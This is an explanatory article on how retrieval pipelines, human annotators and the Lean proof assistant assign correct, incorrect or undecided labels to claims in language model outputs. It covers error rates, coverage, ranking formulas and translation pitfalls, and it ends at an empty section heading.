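# Retrieval and Formal Proof Checking as Sources of Ground-Truth Labels for Language Model Outputs

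## What it means to label a model's claim as correct

Some of the statements a large language model generates are false, so checking an answer means judging each statement separately. A *claim* is one statement in a model's output that can be correct or incorrect. A *label* is the verdict of correct, incorrect or undecided that a person or program assigns to a claim. Researchers call a set of labels *ground truth* when they use it as the standard for everything else they measure.

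Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 statements from eleven models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. When asked whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, one model replied that it normally costs money. Annotators marked this claim as refuted, based on a web page stating that users bear no charge. About 9% of the statements were uncheckable in principle. For example, "The government should be more transparent" expresses a preference, and the statement that Japan spends "a large budget" on scholarships for foreign students is too vague. Replacing "large" with a figure of 22.2 billion yen would make the second statement a checkable claim.

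A *verifier* is a procedure that labels a claim using something outside the model. One kind, the retrieval pipeline, splits a response into claims, searches for documents and labels each claim by whether the documents support it. Another kind uses a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language.

The most familiar use of labels is scoring models. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3, an older model, listed the claims in each answer, looked them up on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure, which gave an error rate for every model tested. Labels can also guide the choice of training data. In *AutoData* (2026), a study of how to select documents for training, Google's Gemini 3 Flash identified clearly wrong factual statements in documents, under instructions to leave doubtful ones alone. Labels can also serve as rewards.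 *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of a method in which a model produces several responses to one prompt, a verifier gives each a 1 or a 0, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. Errors matter most in this last use because training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, including false claims.

### Labels from people

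The most obvious way to label claims is to have a person look them up. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularised the claim-by-claim approach in *FActScore*, for which they paid freelancers to check model-written biographies against Wikipedia. A biography contained roughly 26 to 41 claims, depending on the model, and cost $4 to label. Niwa and colleagues' questions took more work. Three professional annotators each judged 1,952 claims, reading up to ten web pages per claim. This took 294 hours in total, or about three minutes per judgment, and cost $7.50 per claim. By comparison, Fang and Mackenzie (2026) report in *FactSearch* that their automated pipeline costs about $0.018 for a whole response of five claims.

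Technical claims take even longer to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied long research reports written by AI systems, which may contain hundreds of claims that can each take hours to check. They recruited PhD-level specialists to label claims in their own fields and hid some claims with known answers among the rest. Working alone, the specialists labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so the figure mainly measures how often an expert catches a mistake. Accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which the specialists judged disputes between the existing labels and arguments from increasingly capable AI checkers. People seem to be much better at settling an argument than at labelling from scratch, though the resulting labels are no longer purely human.

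Experts also disagree with each other. In *HERA* (2026), an assessment of an AI agent that runs measurements on quantum devices, two experts graded the same claims and differed on 51 of the 145 items that both had ruled on. One expert called 24 items unverifiable and the other called 51 unverifiable, but only 8 items were in both groups.

Published answer keys are no more reliable. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine six benchmarks. In the three that draw on public exercises and exams, the physicists traced 148 of 152 supposed model errors to faulty questions, reference answers or grading. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after correction. The two scores cover different sets of questions, because only 116 of the original 202 survived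 the review. In auditing that benchmark, the physicists also examined only questions where the original grading had marked every attempt by the model wrong, so they could find correct answers that had been rejected but not incorrect ones that had been accepted.

Automatic verifiers are usually tested by how often they agree with people, which underrates a verifier that is more accurate than the people it is compared with. OpenAI found that a web-browsing grader for GPT-5 matched human judgments of claims 75% of the time. When staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the grader had usually caught an error the human reviewer missed.

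### Truth, support and proof

Neither kind of verifier establishes outright that a claim is true. A retrieval pipeline can establish that certain documents support the claim. A proof assistant can establish that a certain formal statement has a proof. Both are evidence of truth, and they fall short of it in different ways.

The use of retrieval to label claims grew out of a technique for answering questions. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) joined a language model to a component that searched 21 million short passages of Wikipedia. This component picked the passages closest to a question, and the model used them to write its answer. They designed the system this way to give the model knowledge that it did not have to memorise and that its developers could update. The same method can also check answers, and the paper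 tests it on a collection of claims labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The system chose the right label 72.5% of the time, against 64.0% for a similar model without retrieval.

Min and colleagues state explicitly that their score counts the claims a chosen source supports and does not measure truth in general. Gaps in the source therefore affect the score. One system wrote that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. This appears in Wikipedia's article on the newspaper but not in its article on Arbore, and an annotator marked the claim as unsupported. A lack of evidence can also count in a claim's favour. Niwa and colleagues told their annotators to accept a claim that something had *not* happened, such as the weather agency not having announced an early start to extreme heat, if none of the candidate pages mentioned the event.

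Whether a claim is correct can also depend on the date. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, so they attached a reference date to every label. Huang and colleagues point out that a claim can match its cited paper and still contradict what the field believes, because the paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

A proof assistant is software for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a precise language. A person or an AI system can find the proof, and the software separately checks that every step follows from the rules. Most formal-proof work with language models uses Lean, whose reference manual describes a small core program, the *kernel*, that only checks proofs. Lean also has automation for writing proofs, but a bug in that automation does not make the system unsound, because the kernel still has to check every proof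 the automation produces.

The kernel's verdict applies to the *formal statement*, which is the claim as written in Lean's language. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel does not compare this statement with the ordinary text it translates. A formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same as that text. Suppose a textbook claim reads "for all positive integers" and the translator writes "for all natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The formal statement now covers an extra case, so it may be false where the original was true, and the kernel cannot detect the difference. Lean's developers also distinguish between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem means, in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*.

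If nobody finds a proof of a claim, the claim may be false or just hard to prove. It can be labeled incorrect only if someone proves its negation, and it stays undecided until either the claim or its negation is proved.

### Where the learned judge sits

A *learned judge* is a language model or trained classifier whose own reading or scoring determines the verdict. In *AutoData*, Gemini 3 Flash was the learned judge, marking factual errors from general knowledge without any documents. Retrieval gives a learned judge evidence to read but does not replace it, because something still has to read the documents and reach a verdict. In Fang and Mackenzie's pipeline, a language model receives each claim along with snippets from the web and answers "factual" or "not factual". OpenAI's graders work on the same principle.

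The choice of judge can matter as much as the evidence. Niwa and colleagues gave LLM-jp-4, a small Japanese model, claims together with the passages that the human annotators had relied on. It labelled 54% of the claims as supported. When the researchers added the original question and the full answer from which each claim came, the share rose to 93%, although the evidence was the same and they had told the model to judge the claim alone. A model given documents also doesn't necessarily rely on them. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it. This is useful in a system for answering questions, but in a checker it means that the verdict may come from the model's memory, which the documents were meant to replace.

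Lean's kernel checks proofs by fixed rules, without a learned judge, so persuasive writing around a proof doesn't affect the result. Learned judges usually play a part earlier, when a claim in ordinary language becomes a formal statement. In *autoformalization*, an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into Lean, and a language model often also decides whether the translation is faithful.

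People can check whether a formal statement matches the original claim. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a large project to check a famous result about Fourier series, in which the main theorems and the definitions needed to state them fit into 170 lines. A mathematician can read those lines to see what the project has proved without reading the proof, which is more than a hundred times as long. This is practical for one important theorem but much less so for thousands of claims from a model. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) compared only selected, high-risk statements with their sources by hand.

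Retrieval-based verification already includes a learned judge, so it is slightly misleading to ask whether such a judge adds anything once verifiers exist. The useful comparison there is with a better judge, or with the same judge without the documents. With Lean, the open questions are how far to trust a judge with the translation into Lean, and what to do about claims that nobody has translated.

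### Error rates, precision and coverage

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is an incorrect claim that the verifier labels correct, and a *false negative* is a correct claim that it labels incorrect. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect claims that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct claims that it rejects. Both rates count only the claims the verifier decides. Gupta and Joshi use these definitions for rewards in training. Fang and Mackenzie reverse them, calling an accepted fabrication a false negative, so it helps to check which convention a paper follows.

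*Coverage* is the share of claims that the verifier labels correct or incorrect rather than undecided. *Precision* is the share of its "correct" labels that are right, and it matters most to someone who relies on those labels.

Precision depends heavily on the claims the verifier receives. Suppose it receives 1,000 claims and decides 750 of them, a coverage of 75%, and that both its error rates are 10%. The table shows the result for two batches of claims.

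| | Mostly true claims | Mostly false claims |
|---|---|---|
| True claims among the 750 decided | 600 | 150 |
| False claims among the 750 decided | 150 | 600 |
| True claims labelled correct | 540 | 135 |
| False claims labelled correct | 15 | 60 |
| Precision | 540 / 555 = 97.3% | 135 / 195 = 69.2% |

The verifier is equally good in both columns. In the second there are simply more false claims to let through and fewer true ones to outnumber them. In general, if a fraction *p* of the decided claims is true, and the false positive and false negative rates are *a* and *b*, then

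precision = *p*(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

Unlike the "correct" labels, the "incorrect" labels are more reliable in the second batch. In the first batch the verifier rejects 135 false claims and 60 true ones, so 69.2% of its rejections are right, compared with 97.3% in the second.

Both situations are realistic. Of the claims that Niwa and colleagues' annotators could decide, 21% were false, which is close to the first column. The second column resembles a model attempting mathematics problems that are mostly too hard for it, where a verifier has to pick out the few correct attempts. A false positive rate that seems tolerable in the first situation can be a serious problem in the second.

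Coverage is easy to overlook because a paper can report excellent accuracy on the claims its method decided and say little about the rest. Niwa and colleagues' human annotators reached a correct-or-incorrect verdict on 62% of the 1,913 statements. All but two of the statements had at least one candidate page, but the pages often did not show whether the statement was correct, as with a claim that the baseball player Shohei Ohtani was born at 21:03. Some pipelines have no undecided label. Fang and Mackenzie's system has to label every claim "factual" or "not factual", so its coverage is 100%, but it tends to choose "not factual" when sources conflict and so rejects some true claims.

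## How a retrieval pipeline labels a response

The basic design of a retrieval pipeline dates from 2023, when Min and colleagues built FActScore to check biographies against Wikipedia. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, which replaced Wikipedia with repeated Google searches. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) kept Google but checked only claims that evidence could settle. Later pipelines have replaced these systems but still use many of their steps. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 are search agents, in which a language model reviews what it has found before choosing what to do next.

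An invented example illustrates each step. Someone asks a model about the lighthouse at Harrow Point and gets this answer: "The lighthouse opened in 1871 and has a red lantern room. Its designer was born in Norway. It is 34 metres tall and has been automatic since 1988. The first keeper had a tame seal. It is the prettiest lighthouse on the coast, so go at sunset."

### Splitting the response into claims

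A language model breaks the response into short statements, because a sentence can be partly right. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. The lighthouse answer contains eight such statements: the opening date, the lantern room, the designer's birthplace, the height, the year of automation, the seal, the remark about prettiness and the advice about sunset.

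Each statement then has to make sense without the others. "It is 34 metres tall" is useless as a search query, so the pipeline rewrites it as "The Harrow Point lighthouse is 34 metres tall." FActScore had no such step. In an example from Song and colleagues, FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography without saying who "he" was. This matters less when every claim is about the same person, but it makes the method hard to use on other kinds of text. SAFE added one model call to rewrite each claim and another to decide whether the claim was relevant to the question. VeriScore rewrites claims as it extracts them, showing the model each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after.

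The last two statements about the lighthouse are an opinion and a piece of advice, and no document could show that either is correct. FActScore and SAFE extract such statements anyway. SAFE's relevance check doesn't reliably remove them, and Song and colleagues found that it sometimes removes checkable claims instead. Song and colleagues instruct the model to extract only claims about a single event or state, including any details of time and place needed to identify it. This produced 0.03 claims per sentence on short stories and 2.08 on biographies, so the filter seems to separate fiction from fact.

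Three human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgments. However, the comparison somewhat favored VeriScore. The researchers asked the raters to pick the list with the least uncheckable content, which VeriScore was designed to produce, and they ran SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money.

Splitting too finely also distorts the result. SAFE split one text about Napoleon's house on Saint Helena into claims that included "Longwood House is a place" and three overlapping claims about its being a museum. In the lighthouse example, a splitter could add "There is a lighthouse at Harrow Point", which is easy to confirm but uninformative. Other claims lose their meaning when split. Song and colleagues cite a claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation. A pipeline could confirm the victory and the reputation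 separately without finding evidence that the victory strengthened his reputation.

### Finding and ranking passages

The pipeline now needs a search query for each of the six remaining claims. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query and collects the titles and snippets of up to ten Google results. Fang and Mackenzie have a model write two queries per claim, because a single query is more likely to turn up only pages that support the claim.

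A commercial search engine ranks its results by methods that the pipeline's developers can't see. A pipeline with its own collection of documents has to rank the passages itself. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement that combines a ranking by keywords with a ranking by meaning.

The usual keyword method is BM25. It gives a passage points for each word it shares with the claim, with more points for rare words. A passage's score is the sum, over the words *w* in the claim, of

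IDF(*w*) × *f*(*k*₁ + 1) / [*f* + *k*₁(1 − *b* + *b* × *L*/*L*avg)],

where *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, *L* is the passage's length and *L*avg is the average length. The constants *k*₁ and *b* are typically about 1.2 and 0.75. The rarity weight is IDF(*w*) = ln[1 + (*M* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5)] for a word that appears in *n* of *M* passages. In a collection of a million passages, a word found in only ten of them has a weight of 11.5, and a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. Repetition helps less and less: in a passage of average length, ten occurrences of a word count for about twice as much as one. The term with *L* stops long passages from winning just because they contain more words.

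BM25 can miss a passage that makes the same point as the claim in different words, such as "the Harrow Point light was first lit in 1871". Ranking by embeddings addresses this. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Pavlíček and colleagues use 768 numbers per text and rank passages by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the claim's list and the passage's list, treated as vectors. But a passage about a different lighthouse may also come out as similar.

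The two methods produce scores on unrelated scales, so adding the scores together makes little sense. *Reciprocal rank fusion* uses only each passage's position in the lists. A passage's combined score is the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the lists in which it appears. Suppose passage A comes first by keywords and eighth by embeddings, while passage B comes third in both lists:

- A scores 1/61 + 1/68 = 0.0311.
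- B scores 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317.

B therefore ranks first. A list adds nothing to the score of a passage it doesn't contain. *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) uses this rule in a system that looks for the scientific paper behind a social media post. A passage that ranks first in one list but is missing from the other therefore scores only 0.0164, less than a passage that ranks fortieth in both.

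The constant 60 makes agreement between the lists count heavily. Without it, A would score 1 + 1/8 = 1.125 and B only 0.667. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, added the constant so that one unusual ranking could not push its top results to the top of the combined ranking. They chose 60 in a pilot test, where the exact value made little difference. The average precision of the combined ranking was 0.207 with a constant of 0, 0.215 with 60 and 0.210 with 500.

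Another option is to rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average. Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, got their best ranking with a weight of 0.9 on embeddings and 0.1 on BM25. With those weights, the top sentence was relevant for 56.0% of claims, compared with 55.4% for embeddings alone and 48.8% for BM25 alone. The gain over embeddings alone is one claim out of 166, and they chose the weights using those same claims.

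Pavlíček and colleagues ran a harder test, searching 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for the evidence behind 128 claims. BM25 retrieved complete evidence for 86 of the claims, embeddings for 111 and the fused ranking for 109. Fusion therefore did much better than BM25 alone but did not improve on embeddings alone.

The last ranking step uses a *reranker*, a model that reads the claim and a passage together and scores how well they match. Reranking is slower than comparing precomputed embeddings, so Pavlíček and colleagues apply it only to a shortlist of at most 40 passages. They pass at most eight of these to the model that judges the claim.

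### Searching more than once

A pipeline may need more than one search to check the claim that the lighthouse's designer was born in Norway. The first search might show that Ada Lorne designed the lighthouse but not where she was born. A second search, for "Ada Lorne born", might then lead to a biography that gives her birthplace as Bergen, Norway. A pipeline that searched only once would have reported no evidence for the claim.

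SAFE writes its queries one after another, but it runs the same number of searches for every claim, however easy. In *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), the model either labels the claim or runs a search at each step, up to a limit. This cut search costs by a factor of 16.5 on average compared with earlier systems. Part of the saving comes from claims that the model labels without searching. On those claims, FIRE is a learned judge whose accuracy depends on what the model learned in training.

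In *SAGE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) built a search agent that judges each short answer as a whole. It writes its first query from the question alone, so that a wrong answer can't influence the search. The model then reads up to three results, summarises them, notes whether they support or contradict the answer and what is still missing, and uses these notes to write the next query. After three rounds, it reads the whole record and gives a verdict. The ten model calls and three searches cost about $0.0043 per answer with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The process takes about 26 seconds, compared with three seconds for a single search and verdict. SAGE could return only one verdict on the whole lighthouse answer, so one wrong date might lead it to reject everything else in the answer.

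*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) leaves more decisions to the model. It trains Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to choose at every step whether to search, open a page or stop with a verdict. The model first trained on 4,361 investigations that GPT-5.1 had supervised step by step. It then trained on claims it had found difficult, with a reward for the right verdict and a small bonus for reaching it without wasted searches. It makes about nine searches and page visits per claim on average, with a limit of 30. OpenFC takes single claims as input, so a whole response must first be split into claims.

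Wang and colleagues' search tool also removes pages that appeared after the claim or have no clear date, and it blocks professional fact-checking sites. These rules make the test fairer, because otherwise the agent could find a published verdict and copy it. Someone who only wants correct labels would have little reason to exclude a good fact-check.

It is unclear how much the extra searching helps. Badshah and colleagues found that three rounds brought the verdicts closer to those of human judges, while Pavlíček and colleagues found no clear gain from several kinds of repeated search with a nine-billion-parameter model.

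### Judging the evidence

A language model then reads each claim with its retrieved passages. In the automated version of FActScore, the prompt consists of the passages, the claim and the words "True or False?", and the verdict is the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. Song and colleagues label a claim supported if the evidence backs every part of it and contradicts none, contradicted if the evidence contradicts at least one part, and inconclusive if some part has no evidence either way or has evidence on both sides. OpenFC splits the inconclusive claims into "Not Enough Information" when evidence is missing and "Conflicting Evidence" when it is on both sides.

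For the lighthouse, the results might look like this:

| Claim about the lighthouse | What the search found | Label |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1871 | A local history gives 1871 | Correct |
| It has a red lantern room | A visitor guide describes one | Correct |
| Its designer was born in Norway | Two passages establish this together | Correct |
| It has been automatic since 1988 | The coastguard's records give 1983 | Incorrect |
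| It is 34 metres tall | The harbour website gives 34 metres, a survey gives 31 | Undecided: sources conflict |
| Its first keeper had a tame seal | Nothing about a seal | Undecided: no evidence |

Pipelines with only two labels must either accept or reject the claim about the height. Fang and Mackenzie's system tends to reject such claims. SAGE must also answer true or false, and Badshah and colleagues report that its judge sometimes relied too heavily on whichever source it had read first. SAGE also has no way to weigh the credibility of sources, so if three tourist websites had copied the figure of 34 metres from the harbour website, it would treat them as three more pieces of evidence.

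The judge can also give a verdict that contradicts its own reasoning. One claim in Pavlíček and colleagues' tests was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge correctly reasoned that this refuted the claim and marked the passage as refuting it, but then entered "supported" as its verdict.

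Their pipeline caught this mistake because it requires the model to assess each passage separately, and a program checks that at least one assessment matches the verdict. When a check fails, the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". This prevented a false positive on the Labor Day claim but also lost the correct label. In one run over 293 claims, the checks changed 24 verdicts. Ten of these had been right, and five of the 14 wrong ones became right because their reference label was "not enough information".

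Requiring a second model to agree can also make the labels worse. Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues accepted a verdict only if a language model and a smaller classifier both reached it, and otherwise labelled the claim "not enough evidence". Results got worse for all three language models they tried. The classifier was much less accurate than any of them, so it often overturned a correct verdict.

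### Turning labels into a score

FActScore is the share of a response's claims that the source supports, averaged over the responses in which the model gave an answer. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind it: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. The lighthouse example violates the third assumption and casts doubt on the second, since the seal counts as much as the opening date. The score also favours cautious responses, because a response with one safe claim gets 100%.

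Wei and colleagues therefore added a term for length. Let *S* be the number of supported claims, *N* the number of unsupported ones and *K* the number of supported claims that a reader would want. Claims irrelevant to the question count towards neither *S* nor *N*. Then

- precision *P* = *S*/(*S* + *N*),
- recall *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1),
- score F1@*K* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* = 0.

Precision here describes the response, whereas earlier it described the verifier. The score is the harmonic mean of *P* and *R*, so it is low if either is low.

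If a response has 18 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones, and the reader wants 30 supported claims, precision is 18/24 = 0.75, recall is 18/30 = 0.60, and the score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60/1.35 = 0.67. If the response were twice as long and equally accurate, with 36 supported claims and 12 unsupported ones, recall would reach its maximum of 1 and the score would rise to 0.86.

The choice of *K* affects which models do well. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the responses they were comparing, 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary user requests, so a model's score depends partly on how much the other models write. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 on their tests and another averaged 56.0. They attribute the gap to length, since the lower-scoring version wrote about nine sentences per response and the other about 16. *K* doesn't affect the labels themselves, so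 anyone who only needs to know which claims are correct can ignore it.

### When the search finds no evidence

The lighthouse response has three correct claims, one incorrect claim and two undecided ones. Its score depends on how the pipeline treats the undecided claims. The table uses *K* = 6.

| Treatment of the two undecided claims | Share supported | F1@6 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as false | 3/6 = 50% | 0.50 |
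| Drop them | 3/4 = 75% | 0.60 |
| Leave them undecided | Between 3/6 and 5/6, or 50% to 83% | 0.50 to 0.83 |

A pipeline can also drop the claim about the seal but count the disputed height as false, which gives 3/5, or 60%. If the splitter had kept the opinion and the advice, and the judge had found no support for either, the share would have been 3/8, or 38%.

The effect can be even larger with real responses. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims from GPT-4's responses using Google results. The results supported 176 claims and contradicted only 9. Another 128 lacked evidence for some part of the claim, and 7 had conflicting evidence. If every claim that wasn't supported counts as false, the score is 55%. If the 135 inconclusive claims are dropped, the score rises to 95% (176/185) but covers only 58% of the claims.

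The "unsupported" category combines contradicted and inconclusive claims. In this sample, 135 of its 144 claims had no clear evidence against them, so treating "unsupported" as "incorrect" would be a serious misreading. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether an unsupported claim is made up.

Counting missing evidence as false makes sense when the source would almost certainly mention the fact if it were true. One system in Min and colleagues' study generated the claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Wikipedia's articles on Faye and the film don't mention each other, which is fairly good evidence that the claim is wrong. Of 30 unsupported claims that Min and colleagues examined closely, 7 were of this kind, and a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted another 13. The same reasoning works badly for the seal, because few people would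 have written about a lighthouse keeper's pet.

Dropping unsupported claims avoids penalizing a model for true but obscure claims, but it lets the model freely invent uncheckable details. It can also make a verifier look better than it is. In preparing two of their four test sets, Xie and colleagues removed the claims that the original annotators had marked "not supported", so the results provide little information about how FIRE handles claims with no evidence.

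Leaving such claims undecided keeps the most information. Wang and colleagues state that "Not Enough Information" does not imply that a claim is false. The drawback is that readers need the coverage as well as the score to interpret the result. A developer who wants to use the labels as training rewards still has to decide what reward to give an undecided claim.

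## How Lean labels a mathematical claim

A retrieval pipeline depends on what people have written about a claim. A mathematical claim can instead get its label from a proof that it is true or false. Taylor notes in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Taylor uses Lean mainly for Mathlib, its main library of human-reviewed definitions and theorems, which covers most undergraduate mathematics and much graduate mathematics.

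### Statement, proof and kernel

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, adapted from a mini-course by VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi:

```
theorem swap_and (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. *P* and *Q* are any two propositions, `h` is the assumption that both are true, and the conclusion is the part just before `:=`. The symbol ∧ means "and", so the statement means that if *P* and *Q* are both true, then *Q* and *P* are both true.

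The rest is the proof, written in *tactics*, which are commands that build a proof one step at a time. The initial goal is *Q* ∧ *P*. The tactic `constructor` splits it into two goals, *Q* and *P*. The line `exact h.2` then proves *Q* with the second half of the assumption, and `exact h.1` proves *P* with the first half.

Running the tactics produces a *proof term*, a single expression that contains the whole argument. Here it is ⟨h.2, h.1⟩, a pair made from the two halves of `h` in reverse order. A person could also write the term directly, without tactics. Other tactics do more, such as solving systems of inequalities or searching Mathlib for a useful theorem, but they all have to produce a term.

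The kernel checks the term against the statement by comparing types. Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 1, for example, can have the type "natural number". As *Propositions and Proofs* in *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains, a proposition is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. Since `h` has the type *P* ∧ *Q*, its first half, `h.1`, has the type *P*, and its second half, `h.2`, has the type *Q*. The pair `⟨h.2, h.1⟩` therefore has the type *Q* ∧ *P*, which matches the theorem, so the kernel accepts it. The kernel would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, whose type is *P* ∧ *Q*.

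A long proof needs far more steps like these, but each one is just as mechanical. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, Lean first translates what the user writes into a simpler core language, which keeps the kernel small. Checking is fast and usually takes less work than finding the proof. Lean's chief architect, de Moura, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that one kernel can check all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

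### Gaps and axioms

Lean also accepts a statement without a proof, with a warning, if the user writes `sorry` where the proof should be. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor (2026) do this with the inequality √(*ab*) ≤ (*a* + *b*)/2 for nonnegative real numbers. This lets someone sketch a long proof and fill in the gaps later. However, a labelling program that looked only for error messages would label the unproved inequality as proved.

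Behind `sorry` is an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. This particular axiom, `sorryAx`, can prove anything, so a finished proof must not depend on it. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three others:

- *Propositional extensionality* (`propext`): two propositions that imply each other are equal, so either can replace the other.
- *Quotient soundness* (`Quot.sound`): when a user groups objects by some relation, related objects become equal. For example, 4 and 11 become the same object if the relation is having the same remainder after division by 7.
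- *Choice* (`Classical.choice`): if a type has at least one member, a proof can use a member of it, even if nobody has a method for finding one.

These axioms imply that every proposition is either true or false, as the *Axioms and Computation* chapter of *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains. Lean can therefore prove "*P* or not *P*" for any *P*. This doesn't help with labelling, because the proof doesn't show which of the two is true.

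Users can add their own axioms, and Lean can't check whether these are consistent. An example in *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, adds a false statement as an axiom and uses it to prove that 2 = 5. The kernel accepts the proof because the conclusion follows from the axiom. Anyone relying on a "correct" label therefore needs to know which axioms the proof used.

### The labelling procedure

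With these parts in place, a program can label a claim as follows:

1. Translate the claim into a formal statement *P*. If this fails, return "undecided".
2. Search for a proof of *P* and also for a proof of its negation, ¬*P*, within a fixed limit on time or cost.
3. Send any proof that turns up to the kernel, and check that it uses only permitted axioms.
4. Return "correct" for a valid proof of *P*, "incorrect" for a valid proof of ¬*P*, and "undecided" if there is neither.

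The table shows how three claims might fare.

| Claim | Result of the search | Label |
|---|---|---|
| *n*² + *n* is even for every natural number *n* | A proof of *P*: the expression equals *n*(*n* + 1), and one of two consecutive numbers is even | Correct |
| *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every natural number *n* | A proof of ¬*P*: *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41 | Incorrect |
| Decimal digit number 10¹⁰⁰ of π is a 7 | No proof of either | Undecided |

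The second claim is true for every *n* from 0 to 39, so testing a few dozen examples would have suggested the wrong label. Either the third claim or its negation must have a proof, because a long enough calculation would decide it, but no computer could finish that calculation with known methods.

A single counterexample refutes a claim about all numbers, which can make a proof of ¬*P* much easier to search for than a proof of *P*. But the program has to negate the whole statement. The negation of "every prime is odd" is "some prime is not odd", and the number 2 proves it. A program that negated only the conclusion would look for a proof that every prime is even, find none, and leave the false claim undecided.

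If the search ever found proofs of both *P* and ¬*P* that the checker accepted, either the checker would have a bug or the axioms would be contradictory. Every other label from the system would then be in doubt, because a contradiction can be used to prove anything.

Failing to find a proof of a claim doesn't refute it. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians looked for a proof for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles found one in the 1990s. Until then, a program that treated failure as refutation would have labelled the theorem false. If a strong prover fails on a claim that looks easy, the claim is more likely to be false, but this doesn't prove it false.

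A better prover may also settle claims that an earlier one left undecided. A coverage figure for Lean therefore applies only to a particular prover and time limit, and it can go out of date quickly.

### A true claim labelled incorrect

The procedure can give the wrong label even when the search and the kernel both work perfectly. Buzzard (2026), in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, offers this tempting translation of Fermat's Last Theorem:

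```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

It means that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

The labelling procedure would find no proof of *P*, because *P* is false. It would almost immediately find a proof of ¬*P* by setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 and *n* to 3. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, and the program would label a true theorem incorrect, which is a false negative. A second kernel would not help, because it would accept the same proof.

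The bad translation leads to a wrong label because the program searches for refutations as well as proofs. A program that searched only for proofs of *P* would have left the claim undecided, but it would also have left every false claim undecided. A less drastic precaution is to review the translation whenever the counterexample is a trivial case such as 0.

The fix is to require *a* and *b* to be greater than 0. *c* needs no condition, because *cⁿ* must then be positive if the two sides are equal. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that Mathlib also includes a statement of the theorem that its maintainers have checked. Most claims in a model's output have no ready-made Lean statement like this.

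A bad translation can also make a false claim provable. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The false claim that subtracting one positive whole number from another never gives a negative result is therefore easy to prove when translated into natural numbers. The procedure would label it correct, a false positive.

### Claims that no search can settle

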